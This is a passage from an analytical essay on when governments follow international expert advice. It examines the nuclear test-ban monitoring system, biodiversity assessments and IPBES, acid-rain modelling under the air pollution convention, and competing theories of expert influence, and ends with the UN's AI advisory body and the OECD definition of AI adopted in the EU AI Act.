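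Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. It remains a signatory and said it would keep its monitoring stations running. China has signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

In late 2025 both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing. President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny, according to Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The network might miss a very small explosion, so it cannot settle every such accusation. The treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspicious site only once it is in force. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised such an inspection in Namibia, according to Коммерсантъ's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают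 возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), an interview with the head of the treaty's organisation.

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor Russia appears to have carried out its threat. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that the monitoring work is also short of money. Even so, governments have spent 30 years building and running most of the monitoring system for a treaty that is not yet in force. They have been much more willing to follow the experts' technical advice than to commit themselves to the ban.

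## Biodiversity: a panel modelled on the climate panel

Biodiversity, the variety of genes, species and ecosystems, has a consultative body that governments modelled on the climate panel. It is a useful test of whether copying a successful panel's form also brings its influence. So far, the body seems to have acquired only some of the climate panel's influence.

### A large report that governments had not requested

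Governments signed the Convention on Biological Diversity in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, together with the climate convention. Unlike the climate and ozone treaties, it did not follow a comprehensive scientific assessment. UNEP (1995) attributed this partly to the complexity of the subject and partly to how scattered its researchers were.

A month after the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, scientific advisers to the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects, recommended an assessment of global biodiversity. More than 1,500 experts contributed, and UNEP launched the 1,140-page Global Biodiversity Assessment in November 1995. It estimated that the Earth had 13 to 14 million species, of which scientists had described about 1.75 million. Vertebrates and flowering plants had recently gone extinct at an estimated 50 to 100 times the natural rate.

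The assessment had little effect on policy. The usual explanation is that governments had not commissioned it and so felt no need to respond. This is probably part of the reason, but the scientists who met at Villach in 1985 had no government mandate either, and their conclusions helped put climate change on the political agenda.

The biodiversity assessment came at a different stage, when governments already had a treaty and needed help deciding what to do under it. Yet it concentrated on the state of the science and on gaps for researchers to fill, and did not analyse international policies. At the launch, UNEP's head, Elizabeth Dowdeswell, said that nobody knew how big a nature reserve had to be to preserve its species. Pointing out that gap was much more useful to ecologists looking for research topics than to officials planning reserves.

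It was also a one-off project. Dowdeswell hoped it would lead to further assessments under the convention, but no permanent body existed to carry them out or to answer governments' questions.

### How governments founded IPBES

The next large attempt, the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2005, involved more than 1,360 scientists and emphasised what people lose when ecosystems decline. That year the French president, Jacques Chirac, called for a biodiversity equivalent of the IPCC. Creating one took seven more years. Andresen and Rosendal (2017), in *The Panel on Climate Change and the Intergovernmental Platform on Biodiversity*, attribute the delay mainly to politics.

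France and Norway were the main supporters of a biodiversity panel, and much of the opposition came from developing countries, whose cooperation matters most for conservation. These countries saw the Convention on Biological Diversity as their main success at Rio because it also covered the sharing of benefits from genetic resources. They feared that a new panel would take political control away from the convention's scientific committee and that more attention to science would mean less money for conservation. The United States had pushed for an intergovernmental climate panel, but no country of similar power took the lead on biodiversity.

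Governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in Panama City in 2012. Its procedures closely resemble the climate panel's, and governments likewise approve each summary for policymakers line by line.

IPBES also changed several things:

- Assessment is only one of its four tasks. It also trains people, encourages research to fill gaps and supports policymaking.
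- Each of the five UN regions has five seats on the 25-member panel that oversees its scientific work.
- Its assessments use indigenous and local knowledge alongside published research. For example, herders may have noticed changes in a pasture over decades in which no scientist visited it.

The last change was meant to make the reports more complete and strengthen their legitimacy. Andresen and Rosendal thought it might cause disputes over scientific credibility, but that does not seem to have happened. In *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030*, an external review of IPBES, Stott, Tshidada and colleagues (2025) report that 89 per cent of survey respondents agreed that IPBES upheld scientific independence and credibility. The same share agreed that it respected indigenous and local knowledge. Most respondents probably already had some connection with IPBES, so these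 figures are weak evidence of what sceptical governments think.

The reviewers call the inclusion of this knowledge a major success, although only two of the 25 members of the scientific panel had expertise in it. IIED (2026), a research institute, is more critical. It interviewed nine authors from IPBES and the climate panel to find out why "meaningful engagement remains elusive". Among other things, it recommends involving indigenous peoples from the moment a report's scope is set and respecting their right to refuse the use of their knowledge. Nine interviews is a small sample. Both judgements could be right, since IPBES can do more than earlier bodies and still involve indigenous peoples too late.

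IPBES took on some of the climate panel's problems by copying its procedures. Stott and colleagues found that line-by-line approval was taking longer and becoming more adversarial, and that delegates were challenging some of the authors' scientific findings. When the two bodies sponsored a joint workshop in 2021, IPBES members thanked the organisers but did not welcome or even take note of the workshop's report.

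### From the 2019 assessment to the Kunming-Montreal framework

IPBES completed its first global assessment in May 2019. It warned that nature was declining at rates unprecedented in human history, as Future Earth's *IPBES Global Assessment Report warns of ‘unprecedented’ decline in nature and species* recounts, and that about a million species were at risk of extinction. It also ranked the five main direct causes:

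1. changes in the use of land and sea
2. exploitation of species, such as fishing and logging
3. climate change
4. pollution
5. invasive species

In December 2022, the parties to the convention adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which has 23 targets for 2030 and four goals for 2050. They would almost certainly have adopted a new plan without the assessment, because their previous targets had expired in 2020. It is harder to tell whether the assessment changed what the plan contained.

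Some of the framework's wording clearly comes from the assessment. Its opening section cites the assessment and repeats the estimate that a million species are threatened. The framework also calls for "transformative" action, a word that commits governments to nothing specific but echoes the assessment's argument that only transformative change could meet the world's goals for nature.

The evidence that IPBES shaped the targets is weaker. The framework addresses all five causes, and the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026) lists them in the same order as IPBES did. However, the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment named the same five in 2005, and the convention's 2010 targets already dealt with them. IPBES probably reinforced this part of the framework more than it created it.

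The best-known target, to conserve at least 30 per cent of land and sea by 2030, had other sponsors. Governments had agreed in 2010 to protect 17 per cent of land and 10 per cent of the sea by 2020. In 2016, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature called for protecting 30 per cent of the ocean. From January 2021, a coalition led by Costa Rica and France campaigned for 30 per cent of both, and more than 100 countries had joined by the time of the Montreal conference. The IPBES assessment gave these countries evidence that nature was declining, but it did not recommend the 30 per cent figure. The target of cutting harmful incentives by $500 billion a year also appears to have come from elsewhere, since it matches an estimate of harmful government support published in 2020 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

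IPBES therefore had a clearer influence on how governments described the problem than on what they promised. The climate panel had a stronger effect on the Paris Agreement, through the net-zero clause.

### What countries have done since 2022

Each country sets its own targets under the framework. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, nearly 90 per cent of its 196 parties had set targets by October 2026, and close to 60 per cent had written national strategies. Fewer than half of the national targets that governments had assessed were on track. The convention's progress report found no fully positive picture for any of the 23 global targets, according to Xinhua's *UN report warns global biodiversity action off track, urges implementation* (2026).

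Dwyer (2026), in *COP17*, a Carbon Brief analysis of the same report, gives figures for each target. The first four show how far plans can run ahead of results:

| Target for 2030 | Countries addressing at least half of its elements | National targets on track or achieved | Progress towards the global target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and manage all areas for biodiversity | 47% | 49% | 50% |
| Restore 30% of degraded ecosystems | 56% | 46% | 50% |
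| Conserve 30% of land and sea | 48% | 50% | 25% |
| Halt human-caused extinctions | 70% | 36% | 0% |

National plans are most complete for the target on extinctions, yet the indicators show no progress on it. This may be partly because species recover slowly and many countries monitor them poorly. Even so, the number of national plans would be a very misleading measure of what the framework has achieved.

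The parties held their first global review in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. They noted "with deep concern" that they would miss the 2030 targets unless action accelerated rapidly. Most of the argument was about money, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). Developed countries had not provided the $20 billion a year they had promised by 2025, and some major economies wanted more countries to pay. The compromise allows countries that want to become donors to "signal interest" in confidential talks before the next conference, in 2028.

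The parties also adopted the Yerevan Pathway, a list of priorities up to 2030 that includes reforming harmful subsidies. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reports nearly $2 billion in new funding. That is about 1 per cent of the framework's annual funding target of $200 billion.

The Yerevan review relied on the convention's own progress report. IPBES planned its second global assessment for 2028, two years too late for the review. Stott and colleagues found that IPBES's timetable often did not match the convention's, and that the convention's officials had to translate IPBES's concepts into terms they could use. One reason is that IPBES is formally independent of the convention, whose parties can request an assessment but cannot instruct its authors.

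IPBES's reports can still feed into the parties' decisions. Third World Network explains that in 2024 the parties asked their scientific committee to consider IPBES's latest findings and draft recommendations from them. This link is weak, because each country decides for itself what to do about the result.

### Why earlier assessments had little effect in India

Frank Biermann's study of India, one of the cases that Clark and colleagues collected, is the best-known attempt to explain why global assessments have less influence in developing countries. He chose India as a pivotal developing country and examined how far bodies such as the climate panel had influenced its policymaking. For industrialised countries he could draw on a large amount of existing research. An early version of the study, *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?*, found that these bodies had some effect in India,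 but a limited one, and gave three main reasons:

- Global environmental problems ranked low on India's national agenda.
- India had little independent capacity to research them.
- Few experts from developing countries took part in the assessments.

The title of Biermann's 2006 chapter, *Whose Experts?*, emphasises the third reason. The choice of authors also affects which questions an assessment addresses and which methods it uses. The climate panel's 1995 report, for example, drew on economic studies that valued a death in a poor country at a fraction of a death in a rich one. India's government protested, and its officials may understandably have distrusted the rest of the economics.

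Biermann recommended paying more attention to developing countries' circumstances and concerns, involving more of their experts, and strengthening their research. He also preferred ongoing bodies that can learn, such as the climate panel, to one-time efforts such as the 1995 biodiversity assessment. The climate panel had faced similar complaints about representation and responded by recruiting more scientists from developing countries and helping to pay for their participation.

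A study of one country cannot show how much each reason mattered. India differed from rich countries in many ways besides its share of the authors, and the low priority of global environmental problems might have limited the effect of even a perfectly representative assessment.

IPBES is a rough test of these remedies because it adopted most of them. It is permanent, gives each region equal seats and trains new experts. Yet Stott and colleagues found weak uptake by governments, and reported that many national officials lacked the staff or training to apply global findings at home. This suggests that fairer participation is not enough to make governments act, though the test is incomplete because experts from developing countries remain underrepresented on many IPBES projects.

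### Why the same form has had less effect

Andresen and Rosendal predicted in 2017 that IPBES would struggle even if it was well designed, because biodiversity is a harder problem for scientific advisers than climate change. Scientists largely agreed that biodiversity loss was severe, so better evidence of it would not remove the main obstacle.

One difficulty is that the causes of biodiversity loss are mostly local. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so every government can learn something about its own emissions from a global assessment. But destroying a hectare of wetland may wipe out a rare frog in one country and do little lasting damage in another. A minister therefore needs advice about particular places, which a global report can rarely give.

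No single measure can do for biodiversity what temperature does for climate policy. Suppose two countries each protect 30 per cent of their land. One chooses desert that nobody wanted to farm, and the other chooses the forests where most of its threatened species live. Both meet the target, but the second has done far more for biodiversity. To address this, the framework also requires effective management, which is much harder to measure than area.

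The climate panel could calculate a carbon budget once governments had chosen a temperature limit. IPBES cannot derive a similar budget from the target of protecting 30 per cent of land and sea, because the area protected does not determine how many species survive.

The costs are probably an even greater obstacle. A power company can replace coal with wind and still sell electricity, while a farmer who leaves a wetland undrained may lose the crop. Andresen and Rosendal point out that food production and other legitimate uses of land and sea directly cause much of the biodiversity loss, and that new technology offers fewer ways around this. The 2026 progress report supports their argument. The targets furthest behind included those on business, consumption, harmful incentives and finance, which all need action from outside environment ministries.

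The treaty is also weak. The framework lets countries choose their own contributions and has nothing like the binding adjustments of the Montreal Protocol. Governments had already missed the biodiversity targets for 2010 and 2020, as the ecologist Tom Oliver said in comments published by the Science Media Centre. But this weakness cannot explain much of the difference from climate change, because countries also set their own pledges under the Paris Agreement. The costs to land users and the lack of a common measure seem to explain it better.

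IPBES may also need more time. It is 14 years old, and at that age the climate panel had achieved little beyond the 1992 convention and the Kyoto Protocol, which was not yet in force. The climate panel's clearest influence on a treaty came in 2015, when it was 27.

Governments have kept using the general model. They created an intergovernmental panel on chemicals, waste and pollution in 2025, and that December they were still negotiating one on antimicrobial resistance, in which germs stop responding to drugs, according to Velasco and colleagues. The chemicals panel may have the easier task, at least where companies can develop substitutes as they did for CFCs. Resistance has more in common with biodiversity, because it depends on what millions of doctors, patients and farmers do, and many of them would have to give something up now for a benefit that mostly goes to others.

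## Which conditions separate influential bodies from ignored ones

The case histories suggest six conditions that might explain why states act on some advice and ignore the rest:

- a binding decision that has to take up the advice
- governments that asked for it
- a remedy that those who must adopt it can afford
- evidence that rivals can check
- a procedure that states accept as fair
- major powers whose interests allow action

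The table rates each case on all six. The ratings are judgements, and several are debatable.

| | Binding decision | Requested | Affordable remedy | Checkable evidence | Fair procedure | Major powers | What states did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone panels on CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tightened limits repeatedly |
| Climate panel on physical science | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Adopted net-zero targets, but emissions rose |
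| Climate panel on cutting emissions | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Disputed | Partly | Used some figures, removed others from summaries |
| Fisheries advice on EU stocks | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Came closer to the advice but usually exceeded it |
| Codex since 1995 | Yes, through the WTO | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Disputed | Split | Treated standards as a benchmark, but the EU kept its bans |
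| Test-ban experts | From 1994 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For monitoring only | Built the network, but the treaty is not in force |
| Biodiversity platform | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Adopted its language more than its remedies |

A single case can show that a condition is not necessary, if the body had influence without meeting it, or not enough on its own, if the body met it and states still did little.

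The second rule is that meeting the first five conditions is not enough. The test-ban experts eventually met all five, yet the ban is not in force because some of the countries that must ratify it will not. The biodiversity platform had a request from governments and a procedure most of its participants trusted, but land users would have to bear high costs.

Governments requested the advice in every case in the table, so the table cannot show whether a request matters. A request is not necessary, because the 1985 Villach conclusions were influential without one. The 1995 biodiversity assessment was also unrequested, and it had little effect. A request probably helps mainly because a government that asks a question is more likely to have a decision to make that depends on the answer.

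Expert bodies can influence states without a binding decision. The climate panel's figures reached British law even though no treaty could tighten any country's pledge. But states have followed expert figures most regularly on ozone and fisheries, where binding decisions recur. Part of that difference may be an illusion, because recurring decisions also leave the best records.

### Comparing a body with itself

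The ozone panels and the biodiversity platform differ in so many ways that it is hard to learn much about any single condition by comparing them. Fewer things differ between one body's work on two subjects, or between its work before and after a reform, because its members, procedures and treaty often stay much the same. Even then, something besides the condition being studied nearly always changes.

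The ozone panels advised on CFCs and methyl bromide under the same treaty, with the same deadlines and voting rule, and the scientific case for controlling both was strong. The main difference was the cost of the remedy to those who had to adopt it, since methyl bromide's producers had no substitutes to sell. The technology panel's experts did find alternatives for most uses. This suggests that a remedy has to look affordable to the people who will pay for it, and that an expert finding that alternatives exist may not convince them.

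The methyl bromide case only partly isolates the effect of cost. The United States was by far the largest user, so the interests of a major power changed along with the cost. The parties had also adopted a looser test for exemptions, though probably because of the same resistance.

The EU's 2013 fisheries reform made advice legally harder to ignore, but this does not seem to have been decisive, because most of the measured movement towards the advice came before the reform. However, the best data end in 2015, and recovering stocks and the new rule on landing unwanted fish also affected the gap between policy and advice, so the reform may have had some effect that the figures don't show.

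Mackerel provides clearer evidence that an advisory body's influence depends on governments making a joint decision. The same organisation kept advising on the same stock, but governments stopped following its advice once they no longer had a common quota. However, a dispute over shares had ended the common quota, so the effect of losing the joint decision cannot be separated from the effect of the dispute.

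Comparing Codex before and after 1995 comes closest to isolating the effect of a link to binding decisions. The new WTO agreement gave Codex standards legal weight, while the organisation, its expert committees and even the disputed hormones stayed the same. Governments sent more delegates and had to defend with evidence any rules stricter than the standards, but the EU kept its bans. A link to binding law therefore seems to make advice harder to ignore, but does not ensure that states follow it.

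Even this contrast is imperfect, because the 1995 hormone vote was secret, the EU had just gained members, and delegates in 1991 already knew about the trade negotiations.

The same governments approve the climate panel's summaries on physical science and on cutting emissions, line by line in both cases. They accepted the physical science finding on cumulative carbon that led to the net-zero clause in the Paris Agreement, but when they approved the summary on cutting emissions in 2014, they removed the figures that sorted countries by income.

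The delegates were arguing about what the figures implied for each country, although mitigation evidence is also harder for rivals to check because it relies more on economics and on assumptions about the future. The cumulative carbon finding leaves open who should cut emissions, whereas grouping countries by income implied who should. The panel's earlier range of 25 to 40 per cent for industrialised countries also concerned who should cut, yet governments cited it repeatedly. It relied on a division between countries that they had already accepted in 1992.

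The mackerel and climate contrasts suggest a condition missing from the original six. States seem to accept advice about a total more easily than advice about their own share, unless they have already agreed how to divide the total.

### A test on acid rain

European air pollution is a hard test of that idea because advisers there calculated a separate emissions cut for each country. Sulphur from power stations and factories drifts across borders and falls as acid rain, which was damaging lakes in Scandinavia by the 1970s. In 1979 governments signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, which now covers most of Europe, North America and parts of Central Asia. It began as a framework for cooperation, and governments later added binding cuts through separate agreements called protocols.

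The first sulphur protocol, in 1985, required every party to cut its emissions or the pollution it exported by at least 30 per cent. *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004), a history written by people who worked on the convention, explains that repeating this approach would have wasted money because a tonne of sulphur does more harm if the wind carries it to thin northern soils than if it falls on soils that can neutralise it, and because some countries could cut emissions much more cheaply than others.

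From 1983 scientists from East and West developed a computer model called RAINS at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna. For the second sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, the model combined four kinds of information:

1. Estimates of what each further cut would cost in each country.
2. Tables from the convention's monitoring programme, EMEP, showing how much of each country's sulphur fell in each square of a map of Europe. Participants called them "blame" matrices.
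3. A map of critical loads. A critical load is the highest yearly amount of pollution that is unlikely to harm an ecosystem in the long term.
4. A target for each square, which negotiators chose.

The model then looked for the cheapest set of national emissions that met every target. In simplified form:

minimise: C₁(e₁) + C₂(e₂) + …

so that in every square *j*: a₁ⱼe₁ + a₂ⱼe₂ + … ≤ target in *j*

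Here *e* is a country's emissions, *C* is the cost of keeping them that low, and *a* is the share of them that lands in the square.

Suppose cutting sulphur emissions costs €500 a tonne in country A and €300 in country B, but 40 per cent of A's sulphur lands on a sensitive forest and only 10 per cent of B's does. Keeping one tonne off the forest costs €1,250 in A (500 ÷ 0.4) and €3,000 in B (300 ÷ 0.1). The cheapest plan for protecting the forest therefore starts with cuts in A, even though each tonne costs less to cut in B.

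Choosing the targets was harder than doing the calculation. In the first runs, no feasible policy could bring pollution below the critical load everywhere. Negotiators then invited each government to set a target for its own territory, but not all did. Without common guidelines, the choices were rather arbitrary, and a strict target in one country could force expensive cuts on its neighbours. The negotiators abandoned this approach and considered several common rules, including one that would have protected the same share of ecosystems in every square.

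They settled on a Norwegian suggestion to reduce the excess over the critical load by the same percentage everywhere, and chose 60 per cent:

target = present pollution − 0.6 × (present pollution − critical load)

A square that received 20 units of sulphur and could tolerate 10 would have a target of 14. Negotiators started the final bargaining from a RAINS scenario based on this rule. Sliggers and Kakebeeke report one estimate that the protocol saved several billion euros a year compared with equal percentage cuts that gave ecosystems the same protection.

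So states did accept advice about their individual shares, apparently because they chose the rule themselves and used the model only to calculate what it required of each country. This had an advantage over negotiating each country's figure separately, since a government that wanted a smaller cut had to explain why the common rule, or the data behind it, was wrong. If the advisers had chosen the 60 per cent rule, governments might have rejected the figures, as they did the climate panel's income groups.

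Governments also had good reasons to trust the figures. They supplied much of the data, and at Oslo they could compare the results of three models. Later, the modellers put their data online and reviewed it with each country. Environmental groups and companies could attend meetings of the task force that supervised this work and run their own scenarios. The monitoring had more secure funding than the climate panel has, because in 1984 governments agreed on a formula for each country's contribution.

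The case broadly fits the six conditions. The advice fed into a binding negotiation, governments had asked for it, and much of the technology for removing sulphur already existed. The case is weaker evidence on which condition mattered most, because the convention met nearly all six by 1994.

Measurements of pollution crossing borders had helped to show that there was a problem, but governments adopted the first cut, of 30 per cent, before they had RAINS, a model that could be used to calculate how much each country should cut. As with ozone, the most precise advice helped states improve a commitment they had already made.

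The later protocols show a drawback of relying on such precise advice. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol set national ceilings for four pollutants, and modellers ran more than 30 scenarios before negotiators had a sense of the trade-offs. IIASA's *The RAINS Model* asserts that governments could not have negotiated this agreement without such a model. That is probably true, though they had negotiated simpler agreements without one. By then, few people outside the process understood RAINS in detail. Sliggers and Kakebeeke also warn that the constant search for consensus could create a "closed shop" in which participants seldom hear dissenting views.

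The convention's advice on persistent organic pollutants, long-lasting poisons such as DDT, had influence well beyond its members. Noelle Eckley Selin's chapter in the volume by Clark and colleagues examines why assessments focused on Europe and North America had such significant influence on global negotiations about these chemicals. That influence is surprising if fair representation is essential, because most of the world had no part in the original work. A plausible explanation is that the regional assessments gave negotiators a concrete starting point. Countries outside those regions could also still bargain over the global treaty.

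Influence in eastern Europe had more to do with power. VanDeveer found that political change mattered more there than better assessments. His explanation, in *European Politics with a Scientific Face* (VanDeveer, 1998), is that officials on Europe's periphery read the assessments largely as a signal of where powerful countries were taking policy. When those countries agreed on the kind of assessment they wanted, smaller countries concluded that they had better pay attention. The smaller countries generally did less of their own research on pollution damage, had fewer institutions to connect assessments with domestic policy, and faced political and economic problems that seemed more important.

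If he is right, the number of countries that adopted a protocol overstates how many were persuaded by its science, because some were responding to what Germany or the EU wanted, which they learned from the assessment.

By 2004, Europe's sulphur emissions were about 60 per cent below their 1980 level. It is hard to tell how much the convention contributed, because the collapse of heavy industry in the former communist countries would have cut emissions substantially without any protocol. A later academic review, *1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, concludes that the convention helped states agree on contentious issues and reduce pollution, but that it still has significant problems with participation, implementation and funding.

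### Does expert consensus persuade governments?

Three theories offer different explanations of why advice works under these conditions. In Haas's theory, experts who share an understanding of a problem can change how governments see their interests. In *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, published by GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, he contrasts such groups with government-appointed experts, who he says tend to offer the advice policymakers want. He also calls the climate panel slow and cumbersome by design. On this view, the ozone scientists had more influence partly because they were more independent.

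Grundmann, in *The role of expertise in governance processes*, doubts that agreement among scientists is what makes governments act. The United States restricted CFCs in spray cans when it had a hypothesis and computer models but no measurements of ozone loss. Its Clean Air Act of 1977 required a "reasonable expectation" of harm and explicitly did not require conclusive proof. When governments met in Montreal ten years later, scientists still could not fully explain the ozone hole. Scientists have since reached a much firmer consensus on climate change, but governments have done less about it.

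This is a good argument against the idea that governments wait for scientific agreement before acting. It is a weaker argument against expert influence, because Grundmann himself thinks that scientists such as Sherwood Rowland were crucial in alerting the public. They had influence as advocates while the evidence was still uncertain, arguing that it was already strong enough to justify precautions.

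Agreement about a problem may achieve little, as the example of forests shows. Governments accept that the world is losing forests at an unsustainable rate, yet developing countries blocked a binding convention, and in 2000 an intergovernmental panel on forests recommended only a forum without power to make policy. Dimitrov, whose work Grundmann discusses, blames a gap in knowledge. Researchers know a good deal about the extent and causes of deforestation, but much less about how it harms other countries. Grundmann doubts that filling the gap would help, since governments that oppose a treaty could also use the new research.

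Dimitrov's explanation fits the air pollution case, where the "blame" matrices provided evidence of cross-border harm. But such evidence can't be the whole answer, because cross-border harm is also well established for climate change. Brazil's negotiator described forests as national resources, and better data might not have changed that position.

### Do interests decide, with advice as decoration?

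Sprinz and Vaahtoranta use a model that predicts states' positions from their vulnerability and costs. They call states with high vulnerability and low costs "pushers", those with low vulnerability and high costs "draggers", and those high on both "intermediates".

There are good reasons to doubt that international bodies cause the policy changes credited to them. All the governments in a treaty receive the same reports but respond very differently, so something about the countries must explain the difference. States also created these bodies to help them cooperate, so the bodies may reflect an existing willingness to act.

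The economist Scott Barrett uses game theory to argue that, because no world government can enforce a treaty, it lasts only if each party does better by staying in than by leaving. In his basic model, a treaty can attract many countries mainly when it adds little to what they would have done alone. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem partly because its trade restrictions made staying outside expensive. Expert advice may help governments draft such a treaty, but in Barrett's account it does not keep them in it.

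In the cases above, interests explain American resistance on methyl bromide and the end of restraint on mackerel, and they fit part of the CFC story. Adil Najam, a scholar of environmental diplomacy quoted by GESDA, says that American and European producers faced growing competition from countries such as Mexico, India and China. A ban would favour companies that could switch to substitutes quickly.

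The model fits some important countries poorly, though. It classed West Germany as a dragger on ozone and the United States as an intermediate, but both supported large cuts by the end of the negotiations. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also discuss Kawashima's interview study of climate policy in five industrialised countries, which found that individual political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan had pushed for emission cuts regardless of the cost or the scientific evidence. This is difficult to explain with either the model or Haas's argument.

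Advice can change what governments expect action to cost and how vulnerable they think they are. The ozone technology panel corrected the industry's claims about feasibility, and RAINS produced a cheaper way to share out sulphur cuts. The advice made a difference in both cases, even if governments were acting in their own interests throughout.

### Does joint problem-solving work because of a threat?

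In *Fixing the Climate* (2022), Sabel and Victor argue that governments often can't negotiate the right solution to a problem in advance because they don't yet know what it is. In their alternative, which they call experimentalist governance, states agree on a broad goal, the firms and officials closest to the problem try out solutions, and a central body compares the results and adjusts the goal.

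The theory also requires a penalty default, a threat serious enough that those who might refuse to cooperate prefer to join the search for a solution. Under the Montreal Protocol, companies that failed to develop alternatives risked losing their markets and facing stricter regulation, according to Foreword Reviews' account of *Fixing the Climate*. CFC consumption kept rising after governments signed the treaty and peaked at 1.3 million tonnes in 1989, according to PlenaMata. This is consistent with the theory, in which the first agreement matters mostly because it starts the search.

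The history of the technology panel fits Sabel and Victor's account better than the usual story of a scientific triumph. Firms cooperated when they expected controls, but they cooperated much less on methyl bromide, where the prospect of exemptions weakened the threat of controls.

Critics question how far the ozone lesson applies elsewhere. Battistoni, in *We Need Political, Not Technological, Innovation*, welcomes experiments at different levels of government but is concerned that the Montreal Protocol is the main example. Green (2021) argues that experimentalist governance will have limited ambition and impact until governments address the conflicts between the winners and losers of climate policy. A coal company may already know that it can stop emitting carbon dioxide by closing its mines, but more experiments would not make it willing to do so.

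A penalty also needs a government or group of governments willing to impose it, so it depends on the interests of major powers. Frank Biermann, also quoted by GESDA, says it is still unclear whether the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did more than the fund that paid developing countries to comply.

The sulphur protocol is another difficulty for the theory. Negotiators did learn by trial and error, replacing target after target until they found one they could accept. But there was no obvious penalty for refusing, and the crucial calculations came from a central model rather than local experiments.

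The three explanations can be compared on five results:

| | Consensus persuades | Interests decide | Joint work under threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits on CFCs, exemptions for methyl bromide | Poor fit | Good fit | Good fit |
| Net-zero clause in the Paris Agreement | Good fit | Partial fit | Poor fit |
| Mackerel quotas far above the advice | Poor fit | Good fit | Partial fit |
| A monitoring network without a test ban in force | Partial fit | Good fit | Poor fit |
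| Different sulphur cuts for different countries | Partial fit | Partial fit | Partial fit |

Governments' interests are the best explanation overall, particularly for failures, but they explain the content of agreements less well. Governments with much the same interests could have signed a Paris Agreement without a net-zero clause, or a second sulphur protocol with equal percentage cuts. Expert advice seems to have had most of its influence on choices like these, within the limits set by interests. A credible threat helps explain why some expert groups produced advice worth following, but it seems to matter mainly where companies hold the knowledge.

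### How far these comparisons can be trusted

Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, but the table has only seven rows. Many of the conditions also occur together. Governments that want a solution are more likely to request advice, fund it and tie it to a decision, so a body's procedures may appear to give it influence when political will produced both.

Five of the seven rows concern the environment, as does the additional test on acid rain, so Codex and the test-ban experts are the only checks on whether the pattern holds in other fields. The cases are also not independent, so their similar results may partly reflect copying. Grundmann notes that the climate panel's founders drew on the ozone experience when they aimed for a single authoritative assessment. Governments later modelled the biodiversity platform on the climate panel.

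Much of the evidence comes from participants. The introduction to *Clearing the Air* acknowledges that the book may not be impartial, and some of RAINS's developers helped write the chapter about it. Anyone rating the cases today also knows how they turned out, so the ratings in the table risk the same circularity as judgements of salience.

The most serious problem is that these bodies are famous, and some forgotten ones may have met every condition in the table without influencing state policy. Clark and colleagues counted two or three assessments a year on climate, ozone and acid rain alone, which implies 20 to 30 between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s. Researchers have studied only a few of them closely. A better test would draw bodies at random from a full list and rate them on each condition before looking at what states did.

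## Whether those conditions hold for artificial intelligence

Consultative bodies on artificial intelligence (AI) are only a few years old, but they have had some influence. Governments have set up two UN institutions that an advisory body proposed, and lawmakers in the EU and the United States have adopted a definition of AI from a non-binding text. But no consultative body appears to have changed what the leading developers build or how fast they build it.

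### What states took from the UN advisory body

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. It published an interim report that December and a final one, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The final report's seven recommendations included an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue among governments.

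Governments acted on both quickly:

1. On 22 September 2024 they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on digital technology, and committed themselves to creating the panel and the dialogue.
2. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly set up both, without a vote, in resolution 79/325.
3. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members.

The dates make the advisory body's influence on the compact less clear. Its final report came out only three days before governments adopted the compact, and an April 2024 draft already contained both ideas. The interim report could have mattered more, since it had called for regular scientific assessment of AI. But France and Canada had proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the climate panel, as early as 2018. The advisory body probably added detail and UN backing to an idea that was already popular.

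States also adopted the less demanding parts of the advice. The advisory body had wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year, but governments agreed to only one meeting a year. It had also recommended a global fund to help poorer countries, and Guterres was still proposing it in November 2026, according to allAfrica (2026).

### A definition that became law

The OECD's definition of an AI system is the best-documented case of AI advice entering binding law. The OECD first published it in 2019 as part of a recommendation that no country has to follow. The US Congress used almost the same words in a 2020 law on AI research. The OECD revised the definition in November 2023, while the EU was finishing its AI Act, and the change is easy to follow from one text to the next:

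| Text | How it describes the system's objectives |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" |
| European Commission's proposal, 2021 | "human-defined objectives" |
| OECD revision, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| UN panel, July 2026 | no mention of objectives |

The wording affects which products the law covers. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed particular techniques, including statistical methods, and could have covered a lot of ordinary software. The final Act instead uses the OECD's test, which is whether a system infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act's preamble says that the definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations.

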